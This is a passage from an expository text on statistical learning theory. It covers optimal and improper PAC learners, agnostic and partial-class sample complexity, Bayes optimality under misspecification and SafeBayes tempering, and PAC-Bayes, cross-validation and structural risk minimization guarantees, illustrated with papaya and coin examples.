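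A majority vote sometimes stays in the class. The majority vote of three softness cutoffs, for example, is the middle cutoff. But if one rectangle contains two smaller ones that do not overlap, the majority vote of all three labels tasty exactly the fruit in the two smaller ones, which no single rectangle can do. *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* (Bousquet and Hanneke, 2020) shows that, under general conditions, a proper learner can achieve the optimal dependence on ε if and only if a quantity called the dual Helly number is finite. A proper learner can achieve this for linear separators, and the one given in the paper is also computationally efficient.

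The optimal learners also differ in computing time, which minimax sample complexity doesn't measure. *Efficient Optimal PAC Learning* (Høgsgaard, 2025) gives an optimal learner that never runs ERM on more than 550d examples at a time. For rectangles, where d = 4, that is 2,200 examples, however large the full sample is. This helps when ERM becomes slow on large samples.

With only two labels, a learner that can output predictors from outside the class saves at most a logarithmic factor in the number of examples. Some classes with an unlimited number of labels are learnable, but not by any proper learner, as Amit Daniely and Shai Shalev-Shwartz showed in 2014. Cohen, Erez and colleagues (2025) recount this result in *Sample Complexity of Agnostic Multiclass Classification* and show that no single dimension determines the agnostic sample size when there are many labels. Up to logarithmic factors,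 that size is (N + ln(1/δ))/ε² + r/ε, where N is the Natarajan dimension, a generalization of the VC dimension to many labels, and r is the number of examples needed for moderately low risk in the realizable case.

### When the best hypothesis makes errors

In the agnostic case with two labels, ERM's excess risk is of order √((d + ln(1/δ))/m), which by the fundamental theorem is the best possible order over all distributions D. But the distributions that rule out a better order are very noisy. Let L* be the lowest risk in H. If L* is zero, the problem is realizable and the excess risk can shrink like 1/m, so we would expect intermediate rates when L* is small but positive.

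Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, give a learner whose risk, with probability at least 1−δ, satisfies

$$L_D(\hat h)\;\leq\;L^*+C\left(\sqrt{\frac{L^*\,(d+\ln(1/\delta))}{m}}+\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{m}\right).$$

A matching lower bound, dating back to work by Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi in the 1990s, shows that no learner can do better at any fixed L*, except in the constant C. The square root contains L* because noise matters only where it occurs. If about a fraction L* of the fruit has noisy labels, the learner gets about L*m noisy examples. Its excess risk on that fruit is of order √(d/(L*m)), or √(L*d/m) when averaged over all fruit.

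For a class of VC dimension 10, a sample of 10,000 and a confidence of 99 percent, the expression in the large brackets is about 0.021 if L* is 0.25, and about 0.005 if L* is 0.01. The plain worst-case expression is 0.038 in both cases. These numbers only show how the bound scales. The proven value of C is 700 million, so at this sample size the full bound is far above 1, which is too large to be informative.

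*Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning* showed in 2024 that ERM does not achieve this bound for small L*. For some classes, every proper learner has an excess risk larger than the bound by a factor of order √ln(1/L*). The value of √ln(1/L*) is about 2.1 when L* is 0.01 and 3.7 when L* is one in a million. The lower bound again uses hypotheses that label exactly d kinds of papaya bad, but now all kinds are good and on sale, and d of them are slightly rarer than the rest. The best hypothesis in H labels those d kinds bad. A proper learner has to identify them from how often each kind appears in the sample, but when there are many kinds, some of the more common ones will appear unusually rarely by chance.

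The same paper gave the first learner to improve on ERM in this respect. The learner looks for two hypotheses that both have nearly the lowest risk but often disagree. Where they disagree, exactly one of them is wrong, so a good part of their errors lies there. The best risk on the remaining instances is lower, and the learner can treat the two regions separately. Its bound still had extra logarithmic factors for very small L*. Mathiasen and colleagues removed these factors with a different method.

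Their method starts from a rule that predicts one hidden label from all the others. Three papayas have eight possible labelings, which we can picture as the corners of a cube. Hiding one label leaves two possible labelings, joined by an edge. The rule gives each edge a direction in advance and predicts the labeling that edge points to. If we hide each papaya's label in turn, the number of mistakes equals the number of edges pointing away from the true labeling.

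Each of the twelve edges points away from exactly one corner, so twelve of the 24 predictions are mistakes however we choose the directions, as in the breakfast example. The directions only determine which labelings the mistakes fall on. Mathiasen and colleagues prove that we can choose directions that favor labelings close to those H produces. If the best hypothesis in H is wrong about j examples, the resulting rule makes at most j + 120√(dj) + 7202d mistakes. The final learner averages the predictions of such rules over growing portions of the sample and uses fresh examples to choose a threshold for the average. It is deterministic and generally improper, and it does not require the value of L*.

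### Fixed labels and undefined predictions

The optimum also depends on which situations the learner must handle. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) considers situations where the features fully determine the label, but possibly by a rule outside H. For example, a detailed medical scan might determine whether an abnormality is present even if no hypothesis in H captures the rule. These situations lie between the realizable and fully agnostic cases.

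The sample size needed here depends on the diameter K of the class, the largest number of instances on which two of its hypotheses disagree. If K is infinite, the sample size can still grow with 1/ε², as in the general agnostic case. If K is finite, memorization helps, because an instance's label never changes. For fixed d and δ, Ben-David and colleagues show that a sample of order K^(1/3)/ε is enough, up to logarithmic factors, and that some classes need that many. An earlier method that relied on memorization alone needed about K/ε. For two hypotheses that disagree on 1,000 instances and an ε of 0.001, K^(1/3)/ε is 10,000, while K/ε and 1/ε² are both a million.

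The learner combines memorization with empirical risk minimization (ERM). Memorization handles the instances in the sample, so the remaining difficulty is rare instances that don't appear in it. In the lower-bound construction, slightly more than half of these have one label, and the learner has too few examples to tell which label is more common.

Another extension uses partial concept classes, in which a hypothesis may be undefined on some instances and an undefined value counts as an error. These classes naturally describe linear separators with a margin, which are undefined on instances too close to the boundary. A set is shattered only if, for every way of labeling it, some hypothesis is defined on the whole set and gives those labels.

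ERM can fail for such classes even when the VC dimension is as low as possible. Suppose one hypothesis labels every papaya tasty, and each of the others labels some finite set of papayas tasty and is undefined elsewhere. No hypothesis predicts "not tasty", so the VC dimension is zero. If 90 percent of papayas are tasty and no two are alike, the first hypothesis has risk 0.1. But the hypothesis defined only on the sampled papayas has the same empirical error, and ERM may return it. Its risk is 1, or 0.9 if the learner fills the gaps with "not tasty". The class is still easy to learn, since a learner can label every papaya tasty without looking at the data.

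A partial class with finite VC dimension is still learnable, but uniform convergence and ERM can fail. Zou (2026) proves in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes* that the optimal sample size is of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε², the same as for ordinary classes. A deterministic learner achieves this using a leave-one-out rule and a threshold, as Mathiasen and colleagues do. The best earlier upper bound was larger by a factor of up to about ln²(d/ε).

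### Optimal in which sense

Whether ERM is optimal therefore depends on which situations are considered and which learners it is compared with. In the table, "optimal" means optimal up to constant factors over all classes of a given VC dimension.

| Situations and hypotheses | Competing learners | Is ERM optimal? |
|---|---|---|
| Realizable | Proper | Yes |
| Realizable | All | No, by a factor of order ln(1/ε) |
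| Agnostic, worst case over all D | All | Yes |
| Agnostic, at a given small L* | All | No, by a factor of order √ln(1/L*) |
| Agnostic, partial hypotheses | All | No, it can fail completely |

In the realizable case, ERM loses no logarithmic factor for some classes, such as softness cutoffs. Any cutoff that fits the sample lies between the two sampled papayas closest to the true cutoff, one on either side. With m examples, its risk exceeds ε with probability at most 2(1−ε)^m, so ln(2/δ)/ε examples suffice.

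Constant factors can matter more than logarithms. For rectangles, which have VC dimension 4, in the realizable case with an accuracy of 0.05 and a confidence of 99 percent, the lower bounds above require at least 88 examples. A classical bound for ERM, which Hanneke quotes, guarantees success with about 2,150. Hanneke's own bound requires about 414,000, and that of Rawal and Zhivotovskiy about 1.7 billion. Hanneke's bound is better than the classical one only for samples more than 10²⁷⁰ times the VC dimension, so at any realistic sample size the learner with the optimal order has the weaker proven guarantee. These constants come from the proofs, and the voting methods may do much better in practice, as they did on the papaya market.

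Optimality up to constants also does not distinguish a good learner from a version of it that discards half of its sample. Exact optimality would distinguish them, but it would not improve the class. The minimax sample complexity measures how hard it is to compete with H, not how well H predicts, so it is zero for a class with a single hypothesis, even if that hypothesis predicts badly.

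## Optimality relative to a prior

Minimax sample complexity measures a learner's performance on the least favorable distribution. If the learner has a prior, a probability distribution over the situations the model allows, we can instead measure its average performance. There is then an exactly optimal algorithm at every sample size, with no unknown constants, but it is optimal only for the average weighted by the learner's own prior.

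### The lowest average loss

The model is now a set of probability distributions P_θ, one for each value of a parameter θ, together with a prior Π over θ. An algorithm A receives a sample S and returns A(S), which may be a classifier or a probability forecast. Write ℓ(A(S), θ) for the loss of that output if P_θ is the true distribution. The Bayes risk of A is its expected loss, averaged over the prior:

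$$r_\Pi(A)=\mathbf{E}_{\theta\sim\Pi}\,\mathbf{E}_{S\sim P_\theta}\big[\ell(A(S),\theta)\big].$$

Drawing θ from the prior and then S from P_θ produces the same pairs, equally often, as drawing S from its overall distribution and then θ from the posterior Π(·|S), which Bayes's rule gives. Hence

$$r_\Pi(A)=\mathbf{E}_{S}\Big[\mathbf{E}_{\theta\sim\Pi(\cdot|S)}\big[\ell(A(S),\theta)\big]\Big].$$

The inner expectation is the expected loss under the posterior given S. An algorithm that minimizes it for every S also minimizes the outer average, which is the Bayes risk. The optimal output is the posterior mean for squared error and the label with the higher posterior probability for classification.

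Suppose two people see a coin land heads 8 times in 10 tosses. One started with the uniform prior Beta(1,1), which treats all chances of heads alike. The other started with Beta(50,50), which puts about 95 percent of its weight on chances between 0.40 and 0.60. After h heads in n tosses, someone with a Beta(a,b) prior assigns probability (a+h)/(a+b+n) to heads on the next toss, as if they had seen a heads and b tails before the first toss.

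| Prior | Forecast for heads | Squared error if the true chance is 0.8 | Squared error if the true chance is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1) | 9/12 = 0.750 | 0.0025 | 0.0625 |
| Beta(50,50) | 58/110 = 0.527 | 0.0744 | 0.0007 |

Each forecast is optimal under the prior that produced it. If the coin's bias is drawn from the uniform prior, the expected squared error after ten tosses is 0.014 for the first person and 0.069 for the second. If it is drawn from Beta(50,50), the errors are 0.017 and 0.002. The theorem applies to both people and gives no reason to prefer either prior.

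Optimality relative to a prior does not ensure that the learner learns anything. A Bayesian with a uniform prior over all functions is optimal under that prior but stays at chance level on unseen instances. Ebtekar and colleagues draw a parallel with natural selection. Suppose that each creature in a population computes some function and dies when it gives a wrong answer. If the first generation contains all functions equally often, the survivors do no better than chance on a new input. Selection here is mathematically the same as updating by Bayes's rule. They conclude that the theory leaves the choice of prior to human designers, and they favor a version of the Solomonoff prior, which weights computer programs by their length.

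### Belief and convenience

The value of Bayes optimality depends on where the prior comes from. Sterkenburg and Grünwald distinguish a subjective stance from a pragmatic one. On the subjective stance, the prior states what the learner actually believes, which one could find out by offering the learner bets. Such a learner must also believe that acting on the posterior is the best available method. Both people in the coin example can reason this way without giving each other a reason to switch.

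On a stricter subjective view, Bayesian updating is justified because any other way of combining the prior with the data would be incoherent. This justification does not depend on whether the forecasts are good.

Most practitioners take the pragmatic stance. They assume that the true distribution is somewhere in the model, but they choose the prior weights for reasons other than their beliefs. In logistic regression, for example, they often give the coefficients a bell-shaped prior centered at zero. The lowest average loss under such a prior is therefore not the loss the learner expects.

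One pragmatic way to choose a prior is to minimize the worst-case expected error. For ten tosses and squared error, that prior is Beta(1.58, 1.58), where 1.58 is half the square root of ten. Forecasting with it gives an expected squared error of 0.0144 whatever the coin's true chance of heads. An algorithm with a lower maximum would also have a lower average under this prior, which the theorem rules out, so this forecast is minimax optimal as well as Bayes-optimal. The uniform prior comes close, with a maximum of 0.0174.

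Posterior convergence gives the pragmatic user a further guarantee. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite results showing that, under weak conditions on the model, one can choose a prior for which the posterior concentrates around the true distribution at a known rate, whichever member of the model that is. The learner's expected error then approaches that of someone who knew the truth. If the coin's chance of heads is 0.8 and 10,000 tosses give 8,000 heads, the person who started with Beta(50,50) forecasts 0.797 and the one who started with the uniform prior forecasts 0.800, so their initial disagreement has almost disappeared.

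These results assume that the model contains the truth and that the prior puts enough probability near it. Someone whose prior excludes all chances above 0.6 will never forecast more than 0.6. For a countable model, a theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins requires only that the true distribution have positive prior probability. In 1986, Persi Diaconis and David Freedman showed that convergence can fail in larger models, even when they contain the truth, if the prior puts too little probability near it. Posterior convergence is therefore conditional, like the guarantees for realizable learning, with a set of distributions in place of the hypothesis class.

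### A good classifier that the posterior abandons

A model can be false and still contain an excellent predictor. Grünwald and Langford (2007) proved in *Suboptimal behavior of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* that Bayesian updating may then fail to find that predictor, no matter how much data it gets.

Bayes's rule needs probabilities, but a classifier gives only labels. Grünwald and Langford use a common conversion, which pairs a classifier c with a noise rate and assumes that the true label differs from c(x) at that rate for every instance x. If c has empirical error e on m examples, the best-fitting noise rate gives the observed labels a probability of 2^(−mH(e)), where

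$$H(e)=e\log_2\tfrac{1}{e}+(1-e)\log_2\tfrac{1}{1-e}$$

is the binary entropy. Up to small terms, the posterior weight of c is then 2 to the power of minus its cost in bits, which is

$$\log_2\frac{1}{\Pi(c)}+m\,H(L_S(c)).$$

Their construction has one good classifier, with risk of, say, 0.2, and an infinite list of bad ones, each with risk 0.35. The bad classifiers are always right on "easy" examples and guess independently on "hard" ones, which make up 70 percent of all examples. The prior decreases slowly along the list, so encoding the k-th bad classifier takes little more than log₂ k bits.

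In a sample of 100,000 examples, about 70,000 are hard. A given bad classifier labels all the hard ones correctly with probability 2^(−70,000), so among roughly the first 2^70,000 classifiers on the list, one probably does, and it makes no errors on the sample. Its place on the list carries a penalty of about 70,000 bits. The good classifier mislabels about 20,000 examples, which carries a penalty of about 72,200 bits, so the bad classifier gets far more posterior weight. More data does not help, because both penalties grow in proportion to the sample and the list always contains another bad classifier that happens to fit the larger sample.

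This defeats a learner who picks the single classifier with the most posterior weight. When the best risk is 0.2, such a learner can be stuck at any risk below 0.361. The full Bayesian method lets all classifiers vote according to their weight, so independent errors could cancel. Grünwald and Langford therefore changed the construction so that 40 percent of examples are hard, and even the good classifier guesses on them. On easy examples, the good classifier is always right, while the bad ones all err together on just under 10 percent of them. The posterior again moves to the bad classifiers, and voting does not cancel their shared errors. The risk stays near 0.259, although 0.2 is achievable.

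In this second construction, no classifier of any kind could do better than the good one. The model's only false assumption is that noise is equally common everywhere, when it actually affects only hard examples. The result holds however high the good classifier's prior probability is, as long as it is below 1. It also holds if the learning problem is chosen at random so that each classifier is the best one with exactly its prior probability.

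This is consistent with the optimality theorem, which averages over distributions in the model. The distributions in the construction are outside the model because their noise varies with the instance. Grünwald and Langford see two possible responses. Some information, such as a prior on which classifier is best, may be impossible to convert into a prior on distributions without loss, in which case Bayesian inference is an incomplete account of learning. Alternatively, there may be a less naive way to convert it.

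Grünwald and Langford argue, in an earlier version of the paper, that people use Bayesian inference on false models all the time, since they rarely know how noise depends on the instance. This is their reply to the objection that nobody designed Bayesian inference for such models. They concede that Bayesians have mostly applied the conversion to classifiers with real-valued outputs, while the classifiers in their paper output only 0 or 1.

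They also explain why the result does not contradict known theorems on convergence in false models. Those theorems typically assume either a simple model, such as one built from a class of finite VC dimension, or a model that contains every mixture of its members. The endless list satisfies neither condition. Adding all mixtures would restore convergence, but possibly to a mixture that classifies worse than the best original classifier.

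### Regression and tempering

Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found similar behavior in ordinary regression. In their simplest experiment, a fair coin toss determines how each data point is generated. On heads, X is a random number between −1 and 1, and Y is noise around zero. On tails, both are exactly zero. The model contains polynomials of degree up to 50, with noise of the same variance at every X. The best curve is the flat line Y = 0, which belongs to the simplest part of the model and has substantial prior weight.

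With 100 data points, standard Bayesian inference instead produced a wiggly curve that predicted badly. The points at (0,0) caused this, even though they lie exactly on the best curve. The same method did very well when trained only on the remaining points, for which the model is correct.

In a longer version of the paper, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) report experiments in which Y depends on 4 of 50 or 100 variables. Standard Bayes performed excellently when the model was correct. When half of the points were at zero, it performed badly and recovered only with very large samples, which had to be larger with 100 variables than with 50. This suggests that it would never recover with infinitely many variables, but Grünwald and van Ommen say they have not proved this.

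They call the mechanism hypercompression. A Bayesian forecast is an average over many curves. If the curves all pass close to zero at X = 0 and spread out elsewhere, their average has little variance at zero and more elsewhere, as the data do. No single member of the model has variance that changes in this way, so the average can assign the data a higher probability than the best member does, even while the posterior favors curves that are individually poor. Standard Bayes therefore works well here for someone who wants only a high probability for the observed outcomes, but not for someone who wants a small squared error.

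Their proposed repair is to temper the likelihood, which means raising it to a power η between 0 and 1, called the learning rate:

$$\Pi_\eta(\theta\,|\,S)\;\propto\;\Pi(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{m}p_\theta(y_i\,|\,x_i)^{\eta}.$$

At η = 1 this is Bayes's rule, and at η = 0 the learner keeps the prior forever. At η = 1/2, 8 heads in 10 tosses count as 4 in 5, and the person with the uniform prior forecasts 5/7, or 0.714. In the first classification example, the same η would reduce the bits for the good classifier's errors from 72,200 to about 36,100. The lucky classifier would still need 70,000 bits, and every bad classifier would need at least about 44,000, so the learner would favor the good one.

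The right η depends on the unknown truth. Choosing it by the usual Bayesian criterion, the probability that the averaged forecast gives to the data, tends to select a value close to 1, because hypercompression makes that probability high. Grünwald's SafeBayes algorithm instead selects the η that minimizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{E}_{\theta\sim\Pi_\eta(\cdot|z_1,\dots,z_{i-1})}\big[-\ln p_\theta(y_i\,|\,x_i)\big],$$

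where z₁, …, z_{i−1} are the earlier data points. This is the expected loss of someone who predicts each point with one distribution drawn at random from the tempered posterior. A collection of individually bad curves scores badly by this measure, however good their average is.

In the polynomial experiment, SafeBayes chose η ≈ 0.4 and predicted well. In the experiments with 50 and 100 variables, it was slightly worse than standard Bayes when the model was correct. With the false model, it needed about twice as many data points to reach the same error, as one would expect when half of them carry little information.

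The evidence for the repair is encouraging but limited. Grünwald proved in 2012 that SafeBayes converges to the best distribution in the model, but the theorem requires bounded likelihood ratios and an average over successive posteriors. Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge in a supplement to the 2017 paper that tempering cannot solve every problem with false models. The algorithm also has more than one version, and *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) found that the version above did better in its examples than one that predicts with the posterior mean of the parameters. If a learner's prior and model are both right, the optimality theorem implies that tempering cannot lower the Bayes risk.

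### Guarantees that survive a mistaken prior

ERM's comparative guarantee does not require a true hypothesis. Sterkenburg and Grünwald say that ERM treats hypotheses as useful or not, so a "wrong-but-useful" model poses no special problem. The guarantee does depend on the size of the class. With the endless list of classifiers, ERM would also choose a bad classifier that happened to fit the data, because the list shatters arbitrarily large sets. If we keep only 1,000 classifiers, including the good one, ERM's guarantee applies however the noise varies. Bayesian updating would also find the good classifier in a list that short.

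For the endless list, a learner can use the same prior in a different way. The Occam's Razor bound, due to Blumer and colleagues, holds for every prior Π on a countable class and every D. With probability at least 1−δ, all hypotheses h satisfy

$$L_D(h)\;\leq\;L_S(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{\Pi(h)}+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2m}}.$$

To prove it, apply Hoeffding's inequality to each h with a failure probability of δΠ(h). These probabilities add up to at most δ.

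Grünwald and Langford show that choosing the classifier with the smallest bound, with δ = 1/m, leads to the lowest risk in the class as the sample grows. In the example with a sample of 100,000, the lucky classifier makes no errors on the sample, but its tiny prior probability raises its bound to about 0.49. The good classifier's bound is about 0.21 if its prior probability is 1/2. So the prior contained enough information to find the good classifier, and the failure came from combining that prior with a false noise model.

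PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, extend this idea to learners who spread their trust over many hypotheses. Let Q be any distribution over H, possibly chosen after seeing the data, and suppose the learner draws a hypothesis from Q for each prediction. The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(Q‖Π), the average of ln(Q(h)/Π(h)) over h drawn from Q, measures how far Q has moved from the prior. Fix Π and a number η > 0 before seeing the data. Then for every D, with probability at least 1−δ, all Q satisfy

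$$\mathbf{E}_{h\sim Q}[L_D(h)]\;\leq\;\mathbf{E}_{h\sim Q}[L_S(h)]+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|\Pi)+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{\eta m}+\frac{\eta}{8}.$$

The proof reuses a step from the ERM bound. With Δ_h = L_D(h) − L_S(h), the expectation of e^(ηmΔ_h) over samples is at most e^(mη²/8) for each fixed h, and therefore also on average over h drawn from Π. By Markov's inequality, with probability at least 1−δ the sample is one for which

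$$\mathbf{E}_{h\sim\Pi}\big[e^{\eta m\Delta_h}\big]\leq\frac{1}{\delta}\,e^{m\eta^2/8}.$$

Jensen's inequality gives E_{h∼Q}[f(h)] ≤ KL(Q‖Π) + ln E_{h∼Π}[e^{f(h)}] for any function f. Setting f(h) = ηmΔ_h and dividing by ηm completes the proof.

Drawing at random from several hypotheses can give a tighter bound than relying on one. Suppose a uniform prior covers 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 fit 5,000 examples equally well. With η = 0.1 and 99 percent confidence, the bound exceeds the empirical error by 0.036 if the learner relies on one of the 100, and by 0.026 if it draws from all of them. For a given sample, the Q that minimizes the bound has weights proportional to Π(h)e^(−ηmL_S(h)). This is a tempered posterior with the number of errors in place of the log-likelihood, so it needs no assumption about noise.

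A mistaken prior weakens these bounds but does not invalidate them. With 5,000 examples and 99 percent confidence, the Occam's Razor bound exceeds the empirical error by 0.023 for a hypothesis with prior probability 1/2, by 0.034 for one with probability 1/1,000, and by 0.057 for one with probability one in a trillion. All three bounds hold for any D, whether or not the prior reflects anyone's beliefs.

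As with ERM's hypothesis class, however, the guarantee fails if the learner chooses the prior after seeing the sample.

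## Choosing among models with the data

A learner has to fix the hypothesis class or prior before seeing the sample, but it can fix several classes and then use the data to choose among them.

In the modulo-19 example of Ebtekar and colleagues, the choice of model can matter a great deal. The straight lines a₁x + a₀ and the functions x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀ form two equally small classes, and each class contains exactly one function that fits the observations at 4, 8 and 11. A line and a function in the second class differ by a cubic, which has at most three zeros modulo 19. So if the true function is a line, every function in the second class is wrong on at least 16 of the 19 numbers, which is an error rate of at least 16/19 if all the numbers are equally common.

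Merging the classes into one class of all polynomials of degree at most 3 does not help, because 19 of its 130,321 members fit the three observations, one for each possible value at 0.

The second class is the first with x³ − 4x² added to every member, although most people would say that the lines are simpler. Ebtekar and colleagues show that such a shift does not change the VC dimension of a class H of binary classifiers either. For any classifier g, the shift reverses the labels that every hypothesis in H gives to the instances that g labels 1. Different labelings remain different, so the new class shatters the same sets as the old one. They conclude that no binary classifier is inherently simple and that only the flexibility of the class matters.

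Observing the true value at a fourth number would rule out at least one of the two fitting functions, because they agree only at 4, 8 and 11.

### Holding out part of the sample

Cross-validation tests the candidates on data not used to train them. In the simplest version, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald call forward-validation, the learner splits m examples into two halves and runs k algorithms, such as ERM with k different hypothesis classes, on the first half. It then returns the resulting classifier that makes the fewest errors on the second half.

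The guarantee follows from the bound for finite classes. After training, the classifiers ĥ₁, …, ĥ_k no longer change, and the second half is a fresh sample of m/2 examples. Picking the classifier with the fewest errors on it is ERM with a class of k members, so the expected excess risk is at most √(ln k/(2·m/2)) = √(ln k/m). Now average over the first half of the sample. The expected value of a minimum is never larger than the minimum of the expected values, so

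$$\mathbf{E}[L_D(\hat h)]\;\leq\;\min_{j\leq k}\mathbf{E}[L_D(\hat h_j)]+\sqrt{\frac{\ln k}{m}}.$$

With 100 candidates and 10,000 examples, the last term is 0.021. With a million candidates, it is 0.037. Another drawback is that each algorithm trains on only 5,000 examples. Full cross-validation mitigates this by dividing the sample into several parts and holding out each in turn. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that a similar bound holds, with a different constant, if the number of parts stays fixed.

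Held-out data can reveal overfitting that can't be seen in the training error. For example, the hypothesis that memorizes its training papayas mislabels about half of the held-out ones, so we would choose any rule with a risk of 0.3 over it. Held-out data are also useful for nearest-neighbor methods, which give an instance the majority label among the k most similar training examples, where the user chooses k. With k = 1, the training error is zero as long as no two examples coincide, so it can't be used to tell whether a larger k would be better. With 5,000 training examples, there are at most 5,000 values of k, and choosing among them on the 5,000 held-out examples adds at most 0.029 to the expected risk.

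The bound can be useful even with many more candidates than examples, but not with exponentially many. Suppose the candidates are classifiers, one trained on each subset of a list of features. With 20 features, there are about a million candidates, and the bound is still 0.037. With 10,000 features, it is 0.83, which is useless. Sterkenburg and Grünwald recommend penalized forms of ERM for such problems.

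The guarantee is relative to the list of candidates. Suppose the list contains only ERM with the two modulo-19 classes, and the true function maps the numbers 0 through 9 to 0 and the rest to 10. This function is also easy to describe, but the best line is the constant 0, which is wrong on 9 of the 19 numbers, and every function in the other class is wrong on at least 13. With enough data, cross-validation would choose the constant. "Anti-cross-validation", which picks the candidate with the most held-out errors, approaches the error of the worst candidate on the list, just as anti-ERM approaches the error of the worst hypothesis in its class.

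### Structural risk minimization

Structural risk minimization (SRM), which Vapnik and Chervonenkis introduced in 1974, chooses among classes without holding out any data. The user lists classes H₁, H₂, …, which may be infinite in number, each with a finite VC dimension dₙ, and gives them weights w(n) that sum to at most 1. For example, Hₙ could contain all polynomial separators of degree up to n, which label a papaya by the sign of a polynomial in its color and softness.

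Each class has the uniform convergence property. Apply it to Hₙ with a failure probability of w(n)δ. These probabilities add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1−δ, every hypothesis h in every class Hₙ satisfies

$$|L_D(h)-L_S(h)|\;\leq\;\varepsilon_n,\qquad \varepsilon_n=C\sqrt{\frac{d_n+\ln\frac{1}{w(n)}+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{m}},$$

where C is a constant. SRM returns the hypothesis for which L_S(h) + εₙ is smallest, using the smallest penalty εₙ among the classes that contain h. Adding a penalty to the training error in this way is a form of regularization. If every class contains just one hypothesis, the VC dimensions are all zero and the weights act as a prior, as in the Occam's Razor bound.

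A polynomial of degree n in two variables has (n+1)(n+2)/2 coefficients, which is also the VC dimension of the class. The table gives the penalties for 10,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and weights of 2⁻ⁿ, with C set to 1 for illustration.

| Degree | VC dimension | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.026 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.032 |
| 5 | 21 | 0.052 |
| 10 | 66 | 0.087 |
| 20 | 231 | 0.157 |

With 10,000 examples, SRM chooses a curve of degree 10 over the best line only if the curve's training error is lower by more than 0.061. With a million examples, a difference of just over 0.006 is enough, so SRM favors low degrees less strongly as the sample grows. At any given sample size, SRM only needs to search a finite number of degrees, because some line always has a training error of at most 1/2, and beyond some degree the added penalty is larger than any possible reduction in that error. With 10,000 examples,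 this rules out every degree above 72.

The guarantee takes three steps. Let ĥ be the hypothesis that SRM returns and n̂ the class that determined its penalty. For every n and every h in Hₙ,

$$L_D(\hat h)\;\leq\;L_S(\hat h)+\varepsilon_{\hat n}\;\leq\;L_S(h)+\varepsilon_n\;\leq\;L_D(h)+2\varepsilon_n.$$

Statisticians call this an oracle bound, because only someone who knew D could tell which h makes the right-hand side smallest. Suppose the best line has a risk of 0.10 and some curve of degree 10 has a risk of 0.02. With 10,000 examples, the bound is 0.152 for the line and 0.194 for the curve, so the line gives the better guarantee despite its higher risk. With 100,000 examples, the bounds are 0.116 and 0.075, and the curve gives the better guarantee.

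The number of examples needed to compete with h depends on h but not on D. Learning theorists call a class nonuniformly learnable if some algorithm has such a guarantee for it. With the same illustrative constant, coming within 0.05 of the best line takes about 10,700 examples, and coming within 0.05 of a given curve of degree 10 takes about 121,500. Since the best hypothesis is unknown, no sample size is guaranteed to be enough. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David consider this a serious weakness compared with ordinary PAC learning.

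A class is nonuniformly learnable if and only if it is a countable union of classes of finite VC dimension. SRM learns every such union. Conversely, suppose some algorithm nonuniformly learns H, and let Hₙ contain the hypotheses for which n examples suffice at ε = δ = 0.1. If Hₙ shattered a set of 2n instances, the worst-case no-free-lunch argument would contradict this guarantee, so each Hₙ has finite VC dimension. The class of all classifiers on an infinite domain is not a countable union of classes of finite VC dimension, so the no-free-lunch theorems still apply to SRM.

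Sterkenburg proves in the 2026 paper that ERM does not nonuniformly learn any class of infinite VC dimension. Given any hypothesis h in the class, for each sample size m we can choose 2m instances that the class shatters, make them equally likely, and let each label agree with h two thirds of the time. For large m, about 30 percent of the instances appear exactly once in the sample, and a third of those have the wrong label. The class can fit any labeling of these instances, so ERM fits the wrong labels too. On average, it therefore predicts the less probable label for at least 10 percent of the instances, which gives an expected excess risk of at least 0.03 however large m is.

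SRM avoids this failure, but only relative to a model that now consists of the whole sequence of classes and their weights. The user could pick one curve of degree 10 in advance and give it its own class with weight 1/4. Its penalty would then be 0.021, lower than for any other hypothesis in the table, including the lines. The philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober raised a related puzzle, the subfamily problem. After seeing the data, we can always describe a sequence that gives a perfectly fitting curve its own class, and SRM with that sequence would have chosen that curve. Sterkenburg answers that the guarantee covers only sequences chosen before sampling, so it gives no support to a sequence described afterward.

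### Short hypotheses and small classes

SRM looks like a mathematical version of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer simpler explanations. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1987) had already proved a theorem supporting the principle in *Occam's Razor*. They measured the complexity of a hypothesis by the number of bits needed to write it down, and showed that, in the realizable case, any efficient method that finds a nearly shortest hypothesis consistent with the data is an efficient PAC learner.

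The main reason is that there are few short strings. Fewer than 2¹⁰¹ hypotheses have a description of at most 100 bits. By the bound for hypotheses in a finite class that make no errors on the sample, 1,493 examples are enough to limit the risk to 5 percent with 99 percent confidence. The permitted length can grow with the sample, as long as it grows more slowly. If it is 10√m bits for m examples, the same calculation limits the risk to 7 percent with 10,000 examples and to 0.7 percent with a million.

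A partial converse also holds. Board and Pitt showed in 1990 that an Occam algorithm, one that compresses the data in this way, can learn any class that is PAC learnable and closed under exception lists. A class is closed under exception lists if changing a hypothesis on finitely many instances always gives another member of the class. The PAC learner's hypothesis makes few errors on the sample, and adding those errors as a list of exceptions gives a hypothesis that fits the whole sample but is still shorter than the data. In Board and Pitt's construction, the length of this hypothesis depended on the confidence parameter δ. Keinath-Esmail (2023) removed that dependence in *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms*.

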